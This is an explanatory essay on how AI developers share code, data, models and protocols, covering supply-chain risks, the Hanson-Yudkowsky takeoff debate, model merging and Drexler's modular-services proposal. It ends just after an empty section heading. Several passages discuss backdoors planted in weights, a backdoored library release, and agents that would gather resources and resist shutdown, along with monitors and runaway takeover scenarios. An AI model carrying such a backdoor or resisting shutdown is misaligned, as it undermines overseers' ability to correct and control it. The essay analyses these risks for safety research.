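# Shared component libraries among AI developers and their effects on coordination, competition and safety

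## What do AI developers share?

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers are the companies, universities and non-profit groups that build chatbots, coding assistants, image generators and similar systems. Many are rivals, but they use many of the same components. A *component* is any part that a developer can build once and use in several AI systems: code, a published algorithm, a dataset, a trained model, or a protocol for exchanging messages between programs. The *shared pool* is the set of components that several independent developers can use, whoever owns them.

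Most of the vocabulary comes from ordinary software. A *library* is packaged code that programmers call from their own programs instead of writing the same functions again. A component that a program needs in order to run is a *dependency* of that program. The component usually has dependencies too, and these become the program's *transitive dependencies*, which its author never chose and may not know about. The place where people develop a component is *upstream*, and everything that others build on it is *downstream*. An *interface* is the agreed way for one component to pass inputs to another and get results back.

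In AI, the chain of dependencies includes models and datasets as well as code. *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem* (2026) gives a small example. ML-Mamba, a project on the code-hosting site GitHub, depends on two language models from Hugging Face, a commercially owned site where developers publish models and datasets. Those models depend in turn on two datasets. Anyone who installs ML-Mamba relies on both models and both datasets, though only ML-Mamba itself looks like conventional software.

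### From data to user

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text, and building one starts with a dataset. The best-known shared source is Common Crawl, which *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) describes as a small nonprofit with a free archive of web pages going back to 2008. Developers can also use curated public collections, such as *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which contains eight terabytes of openly licensed text from 30 sources.

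Leading laboratories combine the public archive with a great deal of private data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names only one large public dataset, Common Crawl. It also lists pages from OpenAI's own crawler, private data from partners, some users' conversations, and synthetic data generated by AI models. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 also lists Common Crawl, along with unnamed datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, data from Anthropic's own crawler, licensed material, and physical texts that the company acquired.

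OpenAI and Anthropic both filed on a European Union template, which the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes as a "common minimal baseline". Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that nobody audits the answers, and that developers report which kinds of source they used but not how much of each. The public therefore knows that both companies use Common Crawl, but not whether it makes up most of their text or a small part of it. Their filings under a Californian disclosure law were even vaguer. The law firm Goodwin (2026) found that neither company identified a specific dataset.

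Next, a *tokenizer* cuts the text into short pieces, called tokens, that the network can process as numbers. Free libraries do this, and a developer can use an existing vocabulary of tokens or make its own. The network must be used with the same vocabulary it was trained on, or the numbers it receives will stand for different tokens.

A network's *architecture* is the layers it has and how they connect. Nearly all current language models are based on the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. The leading laboratories keep largely secret how far they have since moved from the published versions. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose. It gave Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI no points for information about the model itself, a category that includes its size, components and architecture.

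Engineers train the network with a *training framework*, a library that calculates how each of the network's numbers should change after each batch of data. The framework relies on *GPU kernels*, small programs that carry out single operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, on graphics processors. Sharing among rivals is easiest to see at this stage. A mirrored copy of Anthropic's Transparency Hub lists PyTorch, JAX and Triton as the development frameworks behind Claude Opus 4.7. PyTorch began at Meta, JAX began at Google, and OpenAI released Triton, a language for writing kernels. Laboratories also write their own kernels and their own code for running thousands of processors at once. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the work this private code does.

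Training produces *weights*, the numbers that determine the network's behaviour. The first and most expensive round, pretraining, produces a *base model*, which other developers can train further to make their own models. *Fine-tuning* adapts a trained model to a task or a way of behaving, using a smaller, more specific dataset. *Distillation* trains a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs, so that the student learns some of what the teacher has learned without copying its weights.

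Few organisations can afford pretraining, and many others start from weights that somebody else has released. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) reports that Hugging Face hosts more than two million models. It traces one of them, a modest text-sentiment classifier, to 449 code repositories, 24 fine-tuned descendants and 82 public applications. At the top of the industry, however, eight of the 13 companies in the Stanford index keep the weights of their flagship models private, and OpenAI states that GPT-6 Astra is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model. Developers that release weights may still disclose little about their training data. Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in the training-data documentation for Inkling, an open-weights model from Thinking Machines Lab.

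Models also shape one another through data, and this influence is harder to spot. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (Adhikesaven, Sun and Min, 2026) uses a tool that reads papers, model descriptions and code to trace what four unusually well-documented releases depend on: Olmo 3, Nemotron 3 Super, DR Tulu and SmolLM3. Between 75 and 82 percent of the verified links led outside the developer's own organisation. Of 1,654 links, only 28 involved inherited weights, while 350 involved work on the training data, such as generating or filtering it. For example, Meta's Llama 3 rated web pages for educational value, a classifier trained on those ratings selected pages for a mathematics dataset, and SmolLM3 was trained on that dataset. SmolLM3's documentation does not name Llama as a source.

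More than a quarter of the links behind those percentages are indirect, such as a benchmark that the developers used to compare versions, and a language model checked the links. The counts are a lower bound because the tool can find only links that developers have documented. The four releases may also be atypical because their developers document so much. Nobody can draw such a graph for a closed model, but OpenAI has acknowledged that unnamed third-party models supplied synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that the graph would contain some links.

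*Serving software* loads the finished weights, queues users' requests and returns answers. vLLM and Ray Serve are common shared choices. Many operators also quantize the model, which means storing its weights at lower numerical precision so that it runs faster. *Agent tools* let the model take actions such as searching a database, running code or sending a message. Shared libraries such as LangChain link the steps, and shared protocols such as the Model Context Protocol (MCP) describe to the model what each tool accepts and returns. Leading laboratories run their own serving systems and safety filters for their flagship products, and publish little about how much shared code these systems and filters contain.

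*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Stanford's average transparency score for AI developers fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data and computing power were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall reflects a stricter test, since the 2025 edition replaced many of the indicators, but some companies also withdrew information they had previously published.

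### Modular and monolithic at once

A *modular system* is made of parts that connect only through interfaces, so people can replace or test each part separately. A *monolithic system* is trained or built as a whole, and its inner parts cannot be separated and reused.

A chatbot usually combines components that engineers can swap with a neural network whose parts they can't. An engineer can replace the serving software or the safety filter, and the rest will keep working. But there is no known way to move the part of one model that handles French into a rival's model, because training spreads what the model learns over many weights without separating it into distinct pieces. The closest thing to a detachable part is an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning adds to a frozen base model, and an adapter works reliably only with the exact base model it was trained for.

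Whether AI is modular therefore depends on the layer in question. Widespread use of PyTorch shows that developers share the software around the network, but it does not establish that they can trade parts of what their networks have learned.

### Counting the shared stack

The most ambitious attempt to measure the software layer is *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026), an April 2026 paper from the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm. Cesarano and Monperrus assembled a *reference stack*, a complete set of open-source projects from which one could build and run an AI system. They first listed the jobs such a system needs done, from collecting data to monitoring the finished product. For each job, they gathered candidate projects, using a language model to suggest names, and kept only those that a primary source, such as a laboratory's engineering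 blog, showed were used in production. They then checked that every job had at least one project and fixed each project at a released version.

The researchers ended up with 48 projects, which declare 4,664 direct dependencies. Tracing the dependencies of those dependencies led them to 11,508 packages. The 48 projects contain 82.6 million lines of code. Developers who choose these projects also take on another 309 million lines they didn't choose, from the packages the projects depend on. That is nearly four times as much code, and it brings the total to about 392 million lines.

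These numbers show that a working AI system can depend on far more outside code than its builder could read. They do not describe OpenAI, Google or any other laboratory, because the stack is a composite and no one claims that a single organisation runs all 48 projects together. A laboratory may use half of them, keep privately altered copies, or have replaced the parts that matter most to it. The count omits the transitive dependencies of C and C++ components and anything a program loads only while running, such as a graphics driver, but it includes code that a given user would install and never execute. The part of the stack specific to AI is much smaller than the total, because 51 million of the 82.6 million lines belong to general infrastructure for packaging, deploying and monitoring software, much of which any large online service would need.

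### Parts that people can read, and parts that they cannot

Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish two kinds of *artifact*, their word for any lasting object that the software produces or handles, and this distinction matters more for safety than the line count. *Symbolic artifacts*, such as training scripts, prompt templates and configuration files, specify behaviour in explicit logic, so a person can read them and compare two versions line by line to see what changed. *Trained artifacts* are sets of weights, such as base models, fine-tuned and distilled models, adapters and quantized copies. Their behaviour comes from data and a partly random optimisation process, and nobody can infer it by inspection alone. Even if every number differs between two weight files, one has to run the models to find out whether they would answer a given question differently.

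The tools that protect ordinary software are mostly designed for symbolic code. Cesarano and Monperrus identify four properties that these tools provide for conventional code and that AI systems lack.

*Verifiability* means that whoever receives a component can confirm, without trusting its producer, that it is what the producer claims. With well-organised conventional code, anyone can recompile the source and check that the result is identical bit for bit. Repeating a training run does not give identical weights, because processors finish their work in varying order, rounding errors depend on that order, and small differences grow over millions of steps. If an attacker took over a training cluster and planted a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a chosen input sets off), the resulting file would still carry a valid signature. A mismatch with the weights from an honest rerun would not be evidence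 of tampering, since the weights would differ anyway.

With *versioning*, an operator can pin a whole system to a set of versions that work together, and go back to that set when something breaks. For example, some chatbots look up documents before they answer. An embedding model turns each document into a list of numbers, and an index stores the lists. The index works only with the embedding model that produced it, but no file records this dependency. If the operator upgrades the embedding model without rebuilding the index, the system keeps running but the chatbot starts to fetch the wrong documents.

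*Observability* is the ability to notice that a system's behaviour has changed and to identify which part caused the change. For example, a team might rebuild its document index, tighten a safety filter and edit the model's standing instructions within two weeks, after which the answers get worse. The usual monitoring measures speed and error rates, and both look normal, so the team may learn of the problem only from complaints. It cannot tell which change caused the problem unless it has recorded which version of each part produced each answer.

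*Traceability* would let someone list everything that went into a component and everything that others have made from it. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found more than a thousand images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public set of five billion image-text pairs used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The observatory recommended withdrawing the models trained on the set where feasible, but no software linked the dataset to what had been made from it, so nobody could list all those models. The dependency graphs of Adhikesaven and colleagues fill some of this gap, and some of the links they uncovered were unknown to the models' own developers, but the method can find only links that someone has documented in writing.

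Cesarano and Monperrus attribute all four failings to the randomness of training. That explanation is convincing for verifiability but less so for the others. The team with the worsening chatbot could have recorded its versions, and an operator could write down which index belongs to which embedding model. Traceability fails partly because companies have reasons to withhold information, as the two researchers acknowledge. Data licences may forbid disclosure, training methods are trade secrets, and admitting a source may invite a lawsuit. Better tools, rules or contracts would help with these other failings, but they would not make a training run repeatable.

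### Three effects to keep apart

Sharing components affects competition, coordination and the control of risk, which arguments about sharing often conflate. *Competition* covers whether common parts make it cheaper to enter the field, how long a leader can stay ahead, and who gains power by controlling a part that others need. *Coordination* among developers means the ability to agree on interfaces, standards or limits. Among AI systems, it means the tendency of systems with common parts to act alike or work together, whether or not anyone intended it. *Control of risk* covers how faults, attacks and repairs spread. In early 2026, for example, attackers published a backdoored release of LiteLLM, a library for calling many companies' models.

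A single act of sharing can push coordination, competition and safety in different directions. A company that publishes the weights of a strong model lets its rivals start at lower cost. It also makes many products more likely to share the same behaviors and weaknesses. Outside researchers can examine the model closely, but the company can no longer withdraw it.

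## Will AI advance through shared parts or single projects?

A developer that takes most of its improvements from a shared pool will find it hard to get far ahead of rivals who use the same pool, but one that makes its own improvements, in a form nobody else can use, might leave the rest behind. In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated which pattern AI would follow, in blog posts on Overcoming Bias that were later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Their wider subject was whether an AI that could redesign itself would overtake the rest of the world within weeks or even hours, which Yudkowsky called "foom". Both expected machine intelligence to speed up growth enormously, but they disagreed about whether the growth would happen inside one project or across a whole economy.

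### Yudkowsky's case for a single project

On 3 December 2008 Yudkowsky described a future that he thought would not happen. He attributed it to Hanson but warned that he might have misread him. In it, many AI systems, each expert in its own field, trade knowledge and skills. None can do everything a person does, but together with their owners they improve quickly, and everyone who trades with them benefits.

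Yudkowsky doubted that such specialists could exist. A skill like biological research draws on planning, abstraction and the ability to form hypotheses, so a machine that had it could learn many other jobs too. He compared the specialists to a global economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. He then argued that diverse AI systems would have great trouble trading *cognitive content*, which means what a system has learned, as opposed to the algorithm that learned it. The argument goes in steps:

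1. Systems with different architectures store what they learn in different forms. In 2008 nobody could buy ready-made cognitive content and plug it into a new program. A chess programmer could get records of past games, but the program still had to work out what the games taught.
2. Even identical programs have this problem. Suppose two copies of one program each see an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so their thoughts are in effect "written in a different language". If both look at the same apple at the same time, they can match the two concepts and begin to build a common language, but that takes extra work.
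3. It is therefore easier to share raw examples and let each system learn from them. The cheaper computing becomes, the more attractive this is.
4. Improvements to code meet the same barrier. An AI can change its own source code far more easily than it can sell the change to a system written differently.
5. Improvements therefore stay with the system that made them, and so do the further improvements they lead to.

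He allowed that systems from the same code family might trade content if their designers built them to, and that superintelligent systems might eventually overcome the problem of translation. A new general algorithm could also be worth selling, although in 2008 only a few algorithms had come into general use. But a system that could understand such an algorithm and build it into itself would already be able to do AI research. Many systems could trade at that level only if they all reached it before any one of them took off alone.

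Yudkowsky also argued that sharing among AIs would not save humans. A biological brain can't install a better algorithm, and even a brain copied into a computer would be undocumented code that nobody designed for upgrades. The theory of comparative advantage holds that a less productive party can still gain from trade, but Yudkowsky replied that training, supervising and checking an unreliable worker can cost more than the work is worth, which would leave people "like a country that no one can invest in".

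### Hanson's case for shared progress

Hanson answered on 6 December in a post called "Shared AI Wins". He wrote that almost every new technology begins in many forms and later settles on one that seems obvious in hindsight. Steam-powered cars and mail sent through pneumatic tubes were once serious options. As builders learn what works, popular designs gain from scale and from having many users already, and those who keep to an unusual standard become marginal. He therefore thought it was a mistake to judge the future from the incompatible designs shown at conferences about general AI, since visionaries often ignore compatibility, which commercial developers have good reasons to care about.

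Hanson's second argument was that intelligence depends on accumulated content as well as good design. He called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right mathematical design. A cell or a developed economy needs good structure, he argued, but also a huge stock of accumulated detail, and groups whose standards let them pool improvements build up that stock faster than those who work alone and start from scratch. Yudkowsky asked in the comments whether a human baby is an example of raw data combined with the right architecture. Hanson replied that a baby inherits much information about which patterns to look for, and that adults then direct its attention and tell it things.

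Hanson had already offered a historical test. In the 1960s the computer scientist Douglas Engelbart led a team that built tools to help it build better tools, which is roughly what a self-improving AI would do. In 1968 the team showed the public the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Yet it never became radically more productive than other people, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that an effective tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

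Earlier in the debate, Hanson had listed factors that affect how far the best competitor in a field outdoes the others. Leaked information, shared standards and dependence on one another's inputs narrow the gap. The gap widens when prior wins make the next win easier or when designs depend on a few crucial choices. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. They largely agreed about which forces matter but disagreed about how strong each would be.

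### What a runaway lead requires

Private improvements alone do not produce a runaway lead. Suppose two projects have capabilities of 100 and 90, and each improves by 10 percent a year without sharing anything. After ten years they stand at about 259 and 233, and the leader is still 11 percent ahead. The leader pulls away only if being more capable makes it improve faster, so that its 10 percent becomes 12 and then 20 while the follower stays near 10. Yudkowsky expected this to happen once an AI could do AI research, because each gain would speed up the search for the next.

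Sharing works against such a lead by passing the leader's improvements to the follower after some delay. One project can therefore take over only if each gain helps it make further gains, and if those gains leak more slowly than it makes new ones. If both conditions hold, the design of the first such system matters more than anything else, which is why Yudkowsky wanted people to design it with extreme care. If leaks are fast, many owners hold systems of similar strength, so Hanson advised anyone who fears domination by one competitor to promote the factors that narrow the gap. But his advice does not address Yudkowsky's worry about humans, who could lose their place to many AIs that trade with each other as well as to a single AI.

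### Algorithms, code and learned content

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 retrospective on the discussion site LessWrong, compared both men's predictions with what had happened since. It judged Hanson the clear winner on whether AI systems would share cognitive content. Researchers had converged on neural networks, and largely on the transformer. They reused one network's internal encodings in other applications and adapted language models to handle images. They could also average the weights of two image generators with a common origin and get a sensible hybrid. The retrospective also favored Hanson on the spread of algorithms, because a better transformer would help with speech, images and text.

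Several readers thought this was backwards. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* wrote that it seemed "approximately impossible" for two language models to exchange knowledge, other than by training one on the other's outputs. Another sided with Yudkowsky on this point because developers "mostly just retrain AI systems without reusing anything", which should surprise anyone who had believed Hanson. A third defended the retrospective by saying that averaging also works on language models if they share a starting point and the early part of their training. The first commenter replied that this condition rules out most pairs of large models.

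Both camps had good evidence, because the debate runs together three claims: that algorithms spread, that code spreads, and that learned content spreads.

*Algorithms* spread well because a rival can read about one in a paper and write its own code for it, as happened with the transformer. Yudkowsky had made an exception for a few general algorithms, so the transformer does not strictly contradict him, but he badly underestimated how much of the field one such algorithm could cover. How quickly new algorithms spread between laboratories is a separate question, which affects how dangerous a race between those laboratories would be.

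*Code* also spreads, as the common use of PyTorch and Triton shows. Yudkowsky pictured an AI whose knowledge was so entangled with its source code that a change to one program would mean little in another. A neural network stores what it has learned in a file of weights, separate from the code that trains and runs it. That code can be much the same for models that have learned quite different things.

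Yudkowsky did best on *learned content*. Leading developers behave much as he described, taking raw text from common sources such as Common Crawl and training their own models on it. OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra is not a fine-tuned version of an earlier model fits this pattern. The pattern does not prove that importing content is technically hard, because laboratories that keep their weights secret would not trade them even if merging were easy. One commenter on the retrospective also suggested that joining two language models adds little because most of them learn from much the same text.

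By contrast, developers who can't afford pretraining can fine-tune a released base model, importing nearly all of its cognitive content at once. Yudkowsky treated this kind of trade within a code family as a special case, but it has become the normal way for these developers to work.

Hanson's record on content is mixed too. In 2008 he admired Cyc, a project to hand-code common-sense knowledge in a huge database of logically connected facts. In the debate book he expected serious AI projects to import that knowledge if content mattered anywhere near as much as Cyc's founder believed. By 2011 he allowed that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong kind. The retrospective sided with Yudkowsky on Cyc, since modern systems don't need it. Language models do depend on an enormous inheritance of human knowledge, as Hanson said they would, but they get it by training on ordinary text, which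 is close to the approach he had called a fantasy.

In a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson maintained that people overestimated the chance of a sudden takeoff in one place, although he did not put it at zero. He cited research finding that most innovation comes in many small steps, with an occasional large one. He also thought that intelligence consists of many tools that are not fully general, and that human-level AI was probably at least a century away. His view about tools now looks weaker, because a single language model can write programs, translate and answer medical questions, which is closer to Yudkowsky's argument about toasters. But a general system need not come from a single isolated project. One commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* said Yudkowsky was right about the generality of modern architectures, and Hanson about the importance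 of computing power and of large projects that sell their output to the world.

### Merging models with a common ancestor

The most literal way to trade cognitive content is to combine two sets of weights. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, define model merging as combining the parameters of several networks into one without additional training. The simplest recipe averages each number with its counterpart. If θ_A and θ_B are the weights of two models, the merged weights are

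θ = (1 − λ)θ_A + λθ_B,

where λ is the share that comes from model B. *Task arithmetic* starts instead from what fine-tuning changed. It subtracts the base model's weights from those of each fine-tuned version, scales the differences, and adds them all back to the base.

Both recipes assume that a given position in the two files does a similar job. Suppose two tiny networks each have one unit that responds to French and one that responds to computer code. In the first network, French is in unit 1 and code is in unit 2, and in the second the order is reversed. The order doesn't affect how well either network works, but averaging them position by position produces a network in which both units respond weakly to French and code. Real networks spread each ability over many units, which makes matching them even harder. Two networks can therefore learn the same thing but store it differently, which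 is a numerical form of Yudkowsky's apple problem.

Models fine-tuned from the same base are usually easier to merge because they inherit a common layout, which fine-tuning usually disturbs only a little. *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all successful merging methods work on models that share a pretrained base. Specialist versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral, three families of open-weights models, do not share one. Their layers differ in number and size, so many weights have no counterpart to average with. Parts that do the same job may also use different coordinates, and combining several such models can compound their quirks rather than cancel them out.

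A common base does not guarantee a good merge either. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six merging methods on differently fine-tuned versions of four Qwen3 and Llama3 models with three to eight billion weights, using 16 benchmarks. Only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, consistently produced a model better than all the models merged into it. A merge can be useful without meeting that standard, but the result gives little support to the idea that developers can merge any few fine-tuned models and combine their skills.

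### Merging across sizes and families

The 2026 results go somewhat further than the 2023 commenters expected. In *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging*, Fan, Hou and colleagues (2026) merged Qwen models of different sizes without any training. In one version of the method, they enlarged the smaller model to match the larger one's dimensions. They filled most of the new positions with zeros and set up the extra layers to pass their input through unchanged, so the enlarged model behaved almost as before. They then averaged the two models' weights.

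Fan and colleagues merged a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, which averaged 0.7044 on 16 benchmarks, with a 32-billion-weight one, which averaged 0.7424. The merged model averaged 0.7525. Merging two Qwen3 models, with four and eight billion weights, produced an average of 0.7016, compared with 0.6848 for the better original. They also tried the reverse, cutting a 32-billion-weight model down to the size of a three-billion-weight one and mixing a small amount of it into the smaller model, which raised the smaller model's average from 0.5459 to 0.5716.

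These gains came from very unequal mixtures. In the tests that enlarged the smaller model, one parent supplied 96 or 98 percent of the mixture. When the shares were nearly equal, the merged model often collapsed. Gains on some tasks also came with losses on others. In the first pair, a general reasoning score rose from 0.7852 to 0.8241 while a mathematics score fell from 0.6180 to 0.6140. Fan and colleagues chose the best of several ratios by benchmark performance, so a one-point gain may be partly luck. All the models also came from one developer's family. The experiment shows that a difference in size is not an absolute barrier, but it does not show that rivals could swap skills this way.

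Chen and colleagues transferred skills from one model family to another, Qwen to Llama, but they had to train a separate network to do it. They worked with adapters rather than whole models. Their method, HeteroFusion, first pairs parts of the two models by function. The trained network then takes the adapters from both models as input and predicts a correction to the Llama adapter. That adapter changes a block of Llama's weights by BA, the product of two small matrices. HeteroFusion leaves A unchanged and replaces B with B + αΔB, where ΔB is the predicted correction and α sets its strength. Training the network requires a small amount of data from the tasks involved.

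The tasks involved extracting information from text, such as names or the relations between them. They were scored by F1, which combines the share of correct items a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct. Over six datasets, HeteroFusion averaged 71.38 out of 100, and FuseLLM, a distillation method, averaged 63.15. Llama models fine-tuned directly on each task averaged 78.42, so redoing the learning still worked better on average, as Yudkowsky would have guessed. The comparison is a little unfair to HeteroFusion, since each fine-tuned model could specialise in one task.

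Scores also varied widely around the average. On a dataset of vehicle descriptions, the Chen and colleagues method scored 86.71, against 79.47 for directly trained Llama, which suggests that something useful transferred from Qwen. On relations in New York Times articles, it scored 62.26, against 91.00 for direct training. Transfer between families is possible, but so far it is narrow and uneven, and it needs its own training data.

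### Moving knowledge without matching weights

Developers can avoid the matching problem by leaving both networks unchanged, or "frozen", and training a connection between them. A language model can learn to handle pictures this way. A *vision encoder* is a network that turns an image into lists of numbers. A small connecting network, trained on images paired with text, converts these numbers into a form the language model can use. Commenters on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* cited such combinations of frozen models in 2023. The two networks don't need a common ancestor, but the developer needs the weights of both and paired examples, and a connector trained for one pair will not generally fit another. The method closely resembles Yudkowsky's suggestion that two minds could build a common language by looking at the same apple. The captioned images serve the same purpose as the apple, but the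 training takes little compute, whereas Yudkowsky expected the work to be immense.

Distillation requires less access, because the student's developer needs only the teacher's outputs. The student can also differ from the teacher in architecture and starting point, so many methods for combining dissimilar models rely on distillation. According to Chen and colleagues, it requires repeated queries to the teachers, a suitable set of prompts or synthetic text, and further training of the student. The student learns only what the chosen examples bring out, and it may pick up traits that nobody meant to pass on. Even so, the dependency graphs of Adhikesaven and colleagues suggest that content moves more often through training data than as weights.

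Most trade in learned content therefore involves learning it again, as Yudkowsky predicted. But it does not follow that one project would pull ahead, as he concluded. If computing is cheap enough for every project to relearn what it needs, a rival with the leader's algorithms, enough computing power and similar data can do so without buying the leader's cognitive content. Algorithms have spread widely, and much of the text is public. A leader's advantage then lies in what it keeps secret or what only it can afford, such as private data and very large training runs. Yudkowsky's case would be stronger if AI systems inside one laboratory began to find better algorithms faster than outsiders could learn of them. The record since 2008 can't show whether that will happen, because it consists almost entirely of people passing components to other people.

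## Are modular AI systems easier to control?

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mainly about how fast AI would advance and who would end up ahead. Some researchers favour AI made of separate parts for a different reason. They think it might be easier to control. The idea comes from ordinary software, which engineers have long divided into *modules*, parts that connect only through interfaces.

### Hiding decisions behind interfaces

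The classic argument for modules is in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) by the computer scientist David Parnas. He compared two designs for a small program that indexes a list of titles. For each word in a title, the program makes a version of the title that starts with that word. It then sorts all the versions alphabetically.

The obvious design has one module for each step, but the modules all work directly on the same tables in memory, so a programmer who changes how the program stores text has to rewrite nearly all of them. In the design Parnas preferred, each module hides one decision that might later change. Only one module contains the details of how the program stores text, and the others call it when they need a character. A programmer can then rewrite the storage module without changing the others, and a tester can test it separately.

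A modular AI system could be easier to control because people could test, replace or remove a suspect part without rebuilding everything else. But this works only if the written interface covers everything that the other parts rely on. Suppose a sorting module works only when the storage module supplies titles in the order someone typed them, and nobody wrote that down. A new storage module could follow the written interface exactly and still break the sorting.

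### Comprehensive AI Services

The fullest proposal for controlling advanced AI this way is Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). It argues against a common picture of artificial general intelligence (AGI), in which a single agent learns, plans, acts in the world and improves itself. An agent with an open-ended goal would have reason to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off, because both would help with almost any goal.

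Drexler proposed building services instead. In a 2019 summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah defines a service as an AI system that produces a limited result for a particular task using limited time and resources. A translation service could translate better than any human and still have nothing left to do after returning the text.

Such services can together provide general ability because developing a new service is itself a task that services can perform. Suppose a hospital wants a system to schedule its operating theatres. One service would turn the request into a specification, and others would propose designs and train a model. A model of human approval would flag proposals that people would probably object to. Rival services would look for faults, and another would test the product before release. Together, the services could eventually do any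 job, though no single service could. Drexler called this Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS).

AI research could speed up in the same way, since services that find better algorithms would improve the next generation of services without any system rewriting itself. Drexler concluded that there was little practical reason to build an AGI agent, because services would do the tasks customers want done. He still thought somebody would probably build one unless others prevented it, and that advanced services would make building one easier.

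Each feature of the design has its own safety purpose:

| Feature | Intended safety property |
|---|---|
| Bounded tasks, time and resources | Seizing resources or planning beyond the task would not help a service do its job |
| Training separate from use | A released version stays fixed, so it should behave in use as it did in tests |
| Limited information at interfaces | A component cannot use or pass on information it never received |
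| Outside tools for certain abilities | A component has less need to develop those abilities internally, and monitors can see when it uses the tool |
| Specialised components | Testers can examine each ability separately, and a component lacks skills far from its task |
| Competing services and critics | Independent systems can catch one another's errors |

None of these features requires anyone to understand what happens inside a component. For example, a monitor could watch which services a system calls. In Drexler's illustration, a system that organises food production would normally call services for preparing and delivering food, but a call to one that helps synthesise neurotoxins might trigger a warning.

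Two of the features look weaker now than they did in 2019. Shah objected then that a system with access to external memory might plan or learn during use, after its training was over. Current AI agents that keep notes from one session to the next can do this, so fixed weights no longer guarantee that a system's behaviour stays the same. Drexler also expected skills far from a component's task to be reliably absent, such as vehicle guidance in a translation system. But a general language model used for translation can also write software. An operator can still withhold a customer's records from the model, but not anything it learned in training.

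### Would a single system work better?

Shah's main objection was that a single agent would outperform services at most tasks once someone could build one. *End-to-end training* adjusts a whole system according to its final result, without making it follow intermediate steps that people designed. Shah argued that it had beaten structured designs in computer vision and language processing and was starting to do so in robotics. He still expected services to come first, since structured designs tend to need less computing power.

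Drexler answered in the report that end-to-end training works well when a task has one clear measure of success, but he doubted that any single measure could efficiently train a system both to drive and to hold a witty conversation. A specialised component might also generalise better. Children rarely chase balls on roads, so a driving system could benefit from a model of human behaviour that had also learned from places like playgrounds, where they often do.

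Language models partly answer Drexler's challenge, because training them on the single objective of predicting text teaches them many skills at once. His playground example still supports learning from varied situations, but a large general model does that too. Shah was closer to right about what developers would train, although his objection doesn't show that a general model is as easy to control as a modular system.

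Richard Ngo, in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), doubted that people could divide up the work. He gave the example of writing that critique, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went. He couldn't see how an "understanding" service would pass that impression to an "essay-writing" service. Ngo accepted that an advanced AI might contain modules, but he thought it would be uncompetitive to require people to specify them, or even to understand them. Without that requirement, he wrote, each lobe of a human brain would count as a service, and the brain as a whole could still be dangerous.

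Drexler thought this kind of objection wrongly starts from a finished general system that has to be divided up, whereas engineers build complex systems by combining components. A car that talks to its passengers needs vision, planning and speech, which engineers can develop separately. That reply is persuasive for the car but doesn't help much with the essay, where the useful intermediate result may be something nobody can write down.

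Ngo also worried about the overseer that would combine the services. To assign work to other services on unfamiliar problems, it would need broad knowledge of the world and might have to follow plans for a long time, so it would look much like the agent Drexler hoped to avoid. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into bounded services too. They would then disagree about whether a divided overseer could compete with a unified one.

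More recently, in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler describes a process more like that of a large institution. Several models propose plans, people choose among them with advice from other models, and specialised systems carry out bounded parts of the chosen plan. This gives people a definite point at which to intervene, but Ngo had already questioned whether they would keep that role. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategy, the company has a reason to stop asking the executive. *How Lumpy AI Services?* (Hanson, 2019) quotes a related example from Peter McCluskey, in which requiring people to check every subtask in a search for a cancer cure might delay the cure by hours or by months. The safety of the arrangement therefore depends on people being willing to accept delays.

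Hanson thought Drexler and his critics really disagreed about how large AI services would be. They all accepted that interfaces are easier to see and control than the insides of services. But if splitting a service would make it much less efficient, the market would produce large "lumps", each with a wide range of tasks and possibly the wrong values. Economists study a similar question about firms, which can make what they need or buy it from others. Firms tend to make things themselves when those things need close coordination with their main decisions or are hard to write contracts for. Most scholars do not expect unregulated firms to become huge, and Hanson thought AI researchers were too quick to assume that AI would be different. His analogy shows what to measure, but not how large an efficient AI service will be.

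### One general model in many roles

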